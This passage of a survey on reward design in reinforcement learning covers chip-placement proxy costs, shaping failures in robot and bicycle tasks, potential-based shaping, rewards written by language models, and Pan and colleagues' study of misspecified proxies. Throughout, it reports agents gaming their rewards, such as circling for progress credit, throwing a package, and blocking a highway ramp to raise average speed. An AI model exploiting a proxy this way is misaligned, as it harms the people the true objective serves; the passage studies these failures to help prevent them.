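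The new set-up appears to train the method adequately. On Google's version of Ariane, the method reached proxy costs of 0.772 when trained from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, compared with 0.787 calculated from the result in Google's public code repository.

The evidence on pre-training is mixed. Google's engineers had reported that training from scratch took five times longer to reach a good layout than starting from a pre-trained model. Cheng and colleagues found that the two approaches took a similar time on Ariane. On a block of 532 macros, made from four copies of Ariane, training from scratch failed and Google's pre-trained model succeeded. So pre-training, which the 2023 study had left out, can determine whether the method works at all on a large block.

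The overall comparison did not change. On the two larger circuits, human experts had better final measurements than pre-trained AlphaChip in five of six cases. Simulated annealing produced shorter routed wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better proxy cost in six, though AlphaChip had less total lateness in six. Annealing also used far less computation. On the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, it took about 900 processor-hours, against 21,500 for AlphaChip, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

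Google's main remaining argument is that the method works in practice. Google DeepMind describes using AlphaChip on several generations of processors, and according to a 2024 addendum to the *Nature* article, engineers have used it in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Outsiders cannot check how it compared with the alternatives on those blocks, because Google has not released them. On the public 532-macro block, simulated annealing had a slightly better proxy cost (0.693 against 0.707) and 12% less estimated wirelength. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published work by outsiders that had reproduced the *Nature* results.

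Their tests have gaps too. They left out a newer option in Google's code that positions the cell clusters with DREAMPlace, a fast placement program, because they wanted to assess the method as published in 2021. Google's files for its 7-nanometer Ariane lack the timing data needed for a full design run, so they could compare only wirelength estimates and proxy costs on that circuit and its enlarged copies. The 7-nanometer tests with full results used an academic technology model rather than one from a factory.

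Much of this argument concerns how well AlphaChip minimizes its score, the proxy cost, not whether that score is the right one. More computing or better pre-training could lower the proxy cost further. But on the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, and the resulting chip had twice the total lateness.

### Later placers and simpler scores

Many later systems trained on the half-perimeter wirelength of the macros alone, an even simpler score than Google's. MaskPlace, a reinforcement learning system from 2022, rewards each move according to how much macro wirelength it adds, so the policy gets a signal after every move instead of one at the end. But the reward ignores millions of standard cells. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for placement methods, also measures wirelength with the standard cells included. This measure is closer to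 the chip's final performance, but it takes much longer to compute because a program must place the cells first.

In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced ChiPBench, a benchmark that tests AI-based placers on finished designs. They ran layouts from six placers through a complete open-source design flow and judged the final power, speed and area unsatisfactory. Chen and Han (2026) report in *PPAPlace* that all six did worse on the benchmark's 20 circuits than Hier-RTLMP, the flow's own macro placer, which follows the design's structure and data flow rather than minimizing wirelength alone. Across the benchmark, macro wirelength had a linear correlation of only −0.08 with worst lateness.

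A layout with lower macro wirelength can even need more wire after routing. In *EGGPlacer*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of a placer on the 20 circuits. The placer is a diffusion model, which starts from random positions and refines them step by step. The versions differed in whether the model received feedback about the standard cells, temperature, both or neither. For each circuit and version, they averaged three runs and compared the wirelength estimates with the length of wire after routing.

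Each figure was first divided by the average for its circuit. Large circuits have more of every kind of wirelength than small ones, so without this step even a useless estimate would have seemed to work.

| Estimate | Spearman correlation with routed wirelength | Pairs of versions in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Macros only | −0.47 | not reported |
| All parts, cells placed by DREAMPlace | 0.66 | 72.5% |
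| All parts, cells placed by the flow that also routes the chip | 0.92 | 91.7% |

With feedback about the standard cells alone, macro wirelength rose by 42% on average and routed wirelength fell by 6%. A likely reason is that tightly packed macros have short connections to each other but leave too little room for the cells, whose wires then have to go around the macros. Zhou and colleagues warn that the negative correlation comes from these four versions and may not hold for other placers. The correlation also does not mean that lengthening macro wires improves a chip.

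However, their comparison of six methods shows a similar reversal. The two methods with the lowest average macro wirelength had the longest routed wires, and the two with the highest had the shortest. These averages depend mostly on the largest circuits, so they are weaker evidence than the normalized comparison.

The last two rows of the table show that the choice of program also matters. Both estimates count every part of the chip, and the two programs that place the cells use closely related mathematics. Yet the two estimates ranked the same version best on only 8 of the 20 circuits. The estimate from the flow that later routed the chip identified the version with the least routed wire on 18.

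### What twelve more minutes buy

The design software goes through several stages between a wirelength estimate and a finished chip, and timing can be measured at each. Chen and Han measured how well each stage predicts the end result. They took ten ChiPBench circuits with 10 to 132 macros, made 20 layouts of each by varying the settings of Hier-RTLMP, and ran all 200 through the full flow. The table gives Spearman's correlation with the final worst lateness.

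| Measurement | Average correlation | Range over the ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 by definition | – | 3.7 |

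Global routing chooses a rough path for each wire, and detailed routing then fixes its exact position. The rough paths already include most of the detours that delay signals, which probably explains the increase from 0.38 to 0.86. Global routing adds less than four minutes per layout, while getting the exact answer takes another three and a half hours.

With only 20 layouts per circuit, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about ±0.45, so the individual values in the first two rows mean little. The averages over ten circuits are more reliable. All the layouts came from one competent placer, so they span a narrow range of quality here too, which makes them harder to rank. Timing after global routing still ranked them well, so a measurement close enough to the finished chip can work despite a narrow range.

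Twelve minutes is still slow for a reward. 100,000 evaluations would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years on one machine. Chen and Han therefore ran global routing on 5,000 layouts, 500 from each of ten circuits, and trained a neural network to predict the resulting timing. Producing the data took about 63 hours with 16 processes in parallel, and training took 45 minutes. A prediction takes less than a tenth of a second.

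The network receives maps of where cells, connection points, macros and likely wiring are concentrated, along with a graph of the connections between macros. Training penalized it for the gap between predicted and measured values and for putting any two layouts of the same circuit in the wrong order.

The predictor guides the placement of parts directly rather than serving as a reward for reinforcement learning. Every step of its calculation can be differentiated, so a program can compute how a small move of each part would change the predicted timing, and move the parts accordingly. Chen and Han added this signal to DREAMPlace's usual goals of short wires and even density, then used it again to adjust the macros in the finished layout.

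They tested the result on five circuits that were not in the training data, measuring timing after detailed routing. Compared with Hier-RTLMP, worst lateness fell by 22% on average and total lateness by 51%, while power stayed within 2%. Ordinary DREAMPlace had the lowest wirelength estimate of the earlier methods compared, but its worst lateness was 61% higher than Hier-RTLMP's. The gains were 26% and 59% on the three circuits related to ones in the training data, and 15% and 38% on the two unrelated ones.

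Much of the predictor's improvement comes from the choice of design stage used for its training labels. With the same model, training on timing from before the clock network was built gave predictions with a Kendall correlation of 0.13 with the measured timing, and training on timing after global routing gave 0.31. Labels from detailed routing raised the correlation only to 0.34 and took 18 times as much compute per layout.

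A correlation of 0.31 is modest, and the predictor's accuracy varied a good deal between tests. Kendall's correlation averaged 0.58 on new DREAMPlace layouts of the five test circuits, but ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 when Chen and Han trained the predictor on nine circuits and tested it on the tenth. Spearman's correlation was 0.77 on the DREAMPlace layouts and 0.61 on layouts from Hier-RTLMP.

Optimizing against the predictor for too many steps also made the true timing worse. On one circuit, Chen and Han followed the predictor's signal step by step and checked the true timing after global routing. Worst lateness fell from 0.82 to 0.76 of the Hier-RTLMP value over 20 steps, then began to rise after step 22 as the layout moved away from the training data. Their program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing, but this is only a partial safeguard because the prediction has become unreliable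 by then. The harm was small in this case, as 50 steps gave 0.77 and 30 steps gave 0.76.

### Learning the score from expert layouts

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, blame reward design for most of the gap between reinforcement learning and human experts. Experts arrange macros in regular patterns, avoid awkward notches and leave usable space. These habits are hard to write as a formula, but finished expert layouts are plentiful. So for one circuit in each of two benchmark sets, the researchers trained a reward model on 50 expert-assisted layouts of that circuit.

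They treated each finished layout as a sequence of moves, each placing one macro. One reward model learned from comparisons between the expert's position for a macro and a random legal position. The other used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the expert's moves would be best. Both are quick to compute, and neither needs the design software during training. How well these rewards track the real goal depends on the quality of the expert layouts and on how well what the models learned applies to other chips.

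To check the models, Chen and colleagues counted how often each one gave the expert's position a higher reward than every position in a set of random alternatives. The comparison model was right almost every time on the circuits it had learned from, but much less often on a very different one. The inverse model was less accurate on the familiar circuits and more accurate on the unfamiliar one. Policies trained with the inverse model also ranked higher on nearly all final measurements in one of the benchmark sets. Even on one of the training circuits, the more accurate comparison model led to worse routing and timing, which Chen and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

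## Robot control: rewarding partial progress

For many robot tasks, unlike chip layout, the true reward takes almost no time to compute. A simulator can check whether one brick is sitting on another and give a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if not. This reward matches the goal exactly, but it is sparse, so a policy that starts with random movements may never earn it.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, during which the policy set the speeds of nine joints 150 times. When the policy was rewarded only for stacking the bricks, it made no progress.

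### The wait for a first success

If a random attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Suppose random movement brings the fingers to the brick in 1 attempt in 10, 1 in 100 of those attempts lifts the brick, and 1 in 1,000 of those stacks it. Then p is one in a million. A million attempts would take a single robot 87 days, with a 37% chance that none would succeed. With better rewards, Popov and colleagues solved the task in under 10 million decisions, or about 67,000 attempts. The same number of random attempts would have only a 6% chance of including a success.

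The wait for a reward grows so quickly because the probabilities multiply. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) write in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that finding a nonzero reward becomes exponentially harder as a task gets longer or an action has more dimensions. If nine joints must all turn the right way at one moment, a random choice has a one in 2⁹ = 512 chance of getting them right. If the task has two such moments, the chance falls to one in 262,144.

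With rewards for partial progress, the total number of attempts is closer to the sum of the attempts each stage needs than to their product. In the Lego example, a policy rewarded for reaching the brick needs about 10 attempts to reach it for the first time. Once it reaches the brick reliably, it needs about 100 attempts to lift it for the first time, and then 1,000 to stack it. The total is 1,110 attempts instead of a million. Real policies need many successes to master each stage, but even if every stage took 100 times as many attempts, the total would be only 111,000.

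Another remedy is to start some attempts closer to success. Popov and colleagues started attempts at random points along the path of a policy that could already do the task. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and the arm learned within a million decisions, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper wasn't enough. The drawback is that someone, or some earlier policy, must already know how to do the task. Nair and colleagues relied on demonstrations for the same reason.

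### Progress that leads nowhere

Reward shaping needs no demonstrations, but it can change which policy is best. In a well-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded riding toward the goal but did not penalize riding away. They reported that the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

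Circling made sense under that reward. On a circle with a radius of 50 meters, the bicycle gets about 100 meters closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 100 meters farther away during the other half. If the reward was proportional to progress, each lap earned the reward for 100 meters, even though the bicycle ended where it began.

Popov and colleagues had similar trouble with their Lego arm. They paid it at every step, according to how far it had got:

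| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

When rewarded only for lifting and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm still never stacked the bricks. It learned the whole task only after Popov and colleagues added smooth rewards that rose as the fingers got closer to the brick and as the held brick got closer to its place on the other brick.

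Several earlier versions of these rewards failed. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program measured its height at the wrong point, which presumably rose when the brick turned. In another, the arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. In a third, it held the brick but did not stack it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The reward values explain why the arm held on. Holding the brick earns a reward of 0.25 per step, and a finished stack earns 1. If a failed attempt at stacking forfeits the rest of the rewards, letting go is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 25% of the time. An arm that has just learned to grasp will succeed much less often, so it learns to keep holding.

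### Paying for changes instead of positions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a fixed function that assigns a number to every state, for example minus the distance to the goal. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

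where γ is the discount factor used in training. Whatever Φ the designer chooses, the best policy stays the same.

To prove it, add up the extra rewards over a rollout through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one as usual:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the rollout ends in a state whose potential is 0, γᵀΦ(s_T) is 0. If the rollout never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The cancellation happens in every rollout, so it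 also holds on average when actions have random results.

This meets even the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, under which two rewards must rank all policies identically. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change, except rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

For example, suppose a policy starts in cell 0 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the rollout, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A naive progress reward adds 0.5 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. The potential-based version uses Φ = −0.5 × the number of steps to the goal, so Φ is −2 in cell 0 and 0 at the goal.

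| Behavior | True return | With naive progress reward | With potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| Shuttle between cells 0 and 1 forever | 0 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| Walk to cell 3, then shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever | 0 | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Under the naive reward, the best policy is to approach the goal and then move back and forth in front of it. Under the potential-based reward, a step from cell 0 to cell 1 earns 0.9 × (−1.5) + 2 = 0.65, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1.5 = −0.3. The discounted sum of these rewards, if the robot repeats the two steps forever, is exactly 2. Every other policy gets the same bonus, so the only remaining difference is the true return of 0.73 for reaching the goal.

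A smaller naive bonus would also have worked here, because walking straight to the goal is the best policy again when the bonus is below about 0.27 per step. But that limit depends on details such as the discount factor, and it drops to 0.02 when γ is 0.99. The potential-based version doesn't need this tuning.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* test environments, in which a robot must reach a target, use a closely related reward. The reward at each step is a constant times the reduction in the robot's distance from the target, so moving away loses as much reward as moving the same distance closer gains. This matches the theorem exactly only when γ is 1. When γ is 0.99, each loss comes one step after the gain and counts slightly less, so moving back and forth forever earns about half as much as a single forward step, which is seldom enough to matter.

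The same idea would remove the Lego arm's incentive to keep holding the brick. With a potential of 0.25 for a lifted brick, the arm earns about 0.25 once when it lifts the brick and loses it again if it drops the brick. Holding the brick earns nothing more, and at γ = 0.99 the arm loses 0.0025 a step while holding it. An error in measuring the brick's height could still lead the arm to waste training time flipping the brick, but it could not make flipping the best policy.

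### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best, but an algorithm may still take too long to find that policy. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) separates the question of when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one from the question of when the shaped task is easier to learn. Theory covers the first question well but the second much less.

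Much depends on Φ. In theory, the ideal choice is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the corridor, its values are 0.729 for cell 0, then 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With this potential, every step toward the goal earns a total of 0 and every step away earns less, so the immediate reward is enough to distinguish good moves from bad ones. But the designer would have to solve the task first to know these values.

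Designers therefore use estimates. Klassen describes a grid world from the 1999 paper in which a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random one. Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get the approximate number of steps needed, and used the negative of that number as their estimate. They also tried half that value.

A poor estimate can slow learning. Suppose a wall stands between a robot and its goal, and Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The shaping reward encourages the robot to move up to the wall, then penalizes the first several steps of the way around it. Going around is still the best policy, but the robot may take longer to discover it than it would without shaping.

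The proof also assumes that Φ stays the same throughout training and that no potential is left over when a rollout ends. If a rollout stops after a set number of steps, as it did for the Lego arm, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and favors policies that finish in states with a high potential. The designer can fix this by counting the final potential as 0.

These limits may help explain why the theorem has influenced robotics less than its elegance would suggest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 case study of a running humanoid, points out that earlier studies reported faster learning, but mostly in grid worlds and other simple systems. Most successful robot projects have used direct shaping rewards, which lack the theorem's guarantee.

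### How experts choose their rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then tested the effects of this approach in a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. A rollout lasts 200 steps, and the true objective is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of those steps as possible. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

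Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. Kendall's correlation between the rankings was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. So a reward function that worked well under one setting was hardly more likely than any other to work well under a different one.

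The rankings changed with γ partly because changing the discount factor changes which policy a shaped reward favors, so some rewards that suited the task at one value no longer did at another. But the rankings also disagreed when Booth and colleagues switched between four learning algorithms. They tested 107 expert-written rewards that favored the right behavior in easy layouts, and the correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward kept the agent fed for 232,055 of a million training steps with DDQN, but for only 107 steps with A2C. For A2C and one other algorithm, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective, with no shaping.

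Next, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour each to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain true objective, yet 97% of the participants shaped their reward anyway. The results were poor for such a small game:

- With food and water in neighboring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards favored the right behavior. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did.
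- Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. They had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

The second test sets a low bar for finding overfitting, because a discarded reward needed to win with only one algorithm, which might not have been the one the participant was using. The first result is stronger evidence.

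Most of the invalid rewards came from a misunderstanding of the return. Eighty-three percent of the participants judged how good each state was on its own and rewarded it accordingly. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the order of the values looks sensible. An agent can stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food soon ends in thirst and a walk back at −1 a step. This is the same mistake as with the bicycle, since the agent can repeatedly collect the reward for an intermediate stage.

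### Rewards written by language models

A program can also do the trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what a reward can measure. It wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy with each one and measured how well that policy did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with numbers showing how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task.

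The plain success measure is often too sparse to train a policy, but Eureka uses it only to compare policies already trained on a denser reward.

Eureka matched or beat the rewards written by the benchmarks' own researchers on 24 of 29 tasks. Ma and colleagues had kept the training settings that suited the human rewards, which made the comparison harder for Eureka. On the other hand, Eureka could choose among hundreds of candidates by testing them with the same algorithm that it was later graded on. This is the procedure that led to overfitting among Booth and colleagues' participants, so the winning rewards might do worse with a different algorithm. (Researchers have also asked language models to write rewards for policy simulators, which the next section covers.)

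Eureka's feedback consists only of numbers, which may not show how a robot succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead, which counted as a success because the package reached the goal.

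Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5, which can interpret images, to split the instruction into subtasks and write reward code for them. After training, GPT-5 reviews videos of the policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the code. In one round on the package task, it identified that the robot was leaning on the box with its torso. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact that is zero unless both hands touch the box, so the robot earned no reward for moving it with its torso alone.

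The reward is ordinary code that runs quickly inside the simulator for millions of steps. The video model, which is slow and takes a lot of compute, processes only a few videos per policy and never computes the reward itself.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks and four whole-body tasks. They measured each policy's success rate and used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate from videos how closely the policy followed the instruction.

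| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: followed instruction | Whole-body: success | Whole-body: followed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | 52% | 0.47 |
| Human-written, with shaping | 74% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | 17% | 0.28 | 0% | 0.07 |

(For the human-written rewards on whole-body tasks, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its chart, 8% and 0.25.)

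The last row shows that sparse rewards still stall learning in 2026, even with 50 million simulator steps per tabletop policy. Reward Design Agent's advantage over Eureka is less certain, because it selects rewards by how a model rates videos against the instruction, and the final test uses a different model to do almost the same thing. Eureka had no access to these ratings. On success, the independent measure, Eureka did better on the whole-body tasks, but there were only four of them.

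The improvement does seem to come from watching the robot. On two tasks, one from each group, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time. Adding video analysis raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 100% but barely changed the instruction score.

The system uses a lot of computing because every candidate needs its own training run. With one candidate per round instead of eight, success on these two tasks fell from 100% to 20%. The system also has the same problem as the Lego arm. When a humanoid had to catch a basketball and throw it into the hoop, the rewards for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw.

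### Testing a reward before the robot uses it

Reward code needs the exact positions of the hands and the box. A simulator provides these, but a real robot has to work mostly from camera images. Its reward often comes from a reward model that takes video as input and estimates how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1. Training on a real robot is slow, so developers would like to test such a model on recorded videos first.

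In *The Right Kind of Wrong* (November 2026), Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj examined how well these offline tests predict the result of training. They made four versions of an existing reward model, Robometer, by training it further on recordings of failures. The recordings came from an operator guiding the robot arm by hand, from the robot's own attempts, from people doing the task with their hands, and from a simulation. Hand-guided failures took the most work to collect, and simulated ones took almost none once the scene was built.

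They then used all five versions to train a robot arm to take the lid off a pot, pour from a cup and stack cups. The reward combined the model's estimate with a person's judgment of whether the attempt had succeeded. Each trained policy got 20 test trials. Policies trained with the original Robometer had an average success rate of 40% across the tasks, compared with 60% to 73% for those trained with the adapted versions. Adapting the model with the cheap recordings worked nearly as well as using the expensive ones.

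In cup stacking, training with the original reward model reduced the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so the model rated the task as half done before the robot had moved anything.

For the offline tests, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues collected 250 recordings of two other robot policies, and people gave each recording a partial-credit score between 0 and 1. One test used Kendall's correlation to measure how closely a reward model's ranking of the recordings matched the ranking by human scores. The other measured how well the model distinguished successes from failures.

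Both tests gave the original model a poor score on cup stacking, so they would have flagged the harmful reward. But they did not reliably identify the best of the others. Across the 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation with the robot's success rate was 0.40 for the ranking test and 0.24 for the success test. With only 15 points, chance can produce correlations of up to about ±0.51.

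The offline tests may be better than these figures suggest. A success rate from 20 trials has a typical error of about 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, and such noise lowers any correlation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also used the offline tests to decide how many failure recordings to give most of the adapted models. Using 10 of the robot's own attempts per task improved the ranking score, while using 20 made it worse than no adaptation. The rewards tested on the robot had therefore mostly been chosen for their good offline scores, which restricts the range of those scores, as it did with the chip layouts.

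## Simulated traffic, epidemics and driving: plausible rewards that stronger agents exploit

The designers of the Lego arm and the bicycle found the flaws in their rewards only after training had gone wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced such flaws deliberately in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, writing nine proxy rewards that a sensible designer might have chosen. They trained agents of different strengths on these rewards and tracked the true reward as well.

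### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic simulator, the policy tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day for a population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, the policy sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

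Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right things but misjudges their relative importance, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too lightly. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only part of the system. For example, a city that can't afford to monitor every road might monitor only its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

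| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalized too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalized too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health penalized too lightly | Weights | No | No |
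| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement penalized too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Wrong weights lowered it in one of four cases and wrong concepts in three of four, though nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

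### Average speed in place of commute time

Suppose 90 cars are on a highway and 10 are on a ramp, and each has 5 km to go. If the ramp cars merge, everyone slows to 60 km/h and arrives in 5 minutes. But if the first car on the ramp is self-driving and stops, trapping the nine behind it for an hour, the highway cars speed up to 75 km/h and arrive in 4 minutes, while the ramp cars arrive after 64 minutes.

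| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of all cars, first 4 minutes | 60 km/h | 67.5 km/h |
| Average commute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Blocking the ramp raises the proxy, average speed, by 12.5% but doubles the commute. The two results differ because a stopped car counts as 0 km/h however long it waits, while every extra minute of waiting lengthens its commute. Blocking raises the average speed here because the ramp holds so few cars. With a tenth of the cars stopped, the others need to go only 11% faster to raise the average, whereas they would have to double their speed if half the cars were on the ramp.

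The trained agents behaved much like this. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp.

### Stronger agents, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the five harmful cases, agents with larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these cases, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell abruptly past a certain network size, as the agent switched to qualitatively different behavior. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of this.

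They also tested three other ways to strengthen an agent:

- In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with this proxy.
- In traffic, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.
- In the epidemic, testing more of the population gave the policy better information. The true reward tended to fall slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy.

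In the last two cases, someone watching only the proxy would have noticed nothing.

Optimizers have also improved since 2022. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a method based on a language model found much better policies for the traffic and glucose tasks than standard reinforcement learning did with the same number of simulator steps.

Whether two of the five results count as failures depends on what one accepts as the true objective. In the epidemic, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and the true reward fell only because it included a political penalty for imposing rules without an obvious emergency. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and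 colleagues assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. At those prices, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Cost is the true objective for a patient who struggles to pay, but many other patients would choose the proxy.

The proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true return over 30 rollouts, once early in training and once when the policy reached its highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower the second time but still clearly positive, even in most cases where the true reward had fallen. Only the proxy that used average speed at the merge had a negative correlation.

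They also tried to detect harmful policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable but not outstanding results. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. In each of five cases, the best of three detectors scored between 71% and 89%, but the best detector varied from case to case, and each scored below 60% at least once. These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so they may also flag a policy that is unusually good.

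### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

In theory, nearly every proxy can fail like this. Skalse and colleagues proved, as described earlier, that when policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

Their cleaning robot example shows how much the probabilities matter. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms cleaned, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, this proxy is unhackable. Raising the proxy score requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and skipping the kitchen lowers the true reward by at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall.

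The robot may also clean a room on only some days. Policy A cleans the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten, for an average proxy reward of 1.1 and an average true reward of 1.1. Policy B cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. The proxy ranks A higher, though B has a much higher true reward.

The general reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The reward for each action in each state is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which changing these frequencies raises the return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behavior raises one return and lowers the other, and a policy that can use any action probabilities can make that change.

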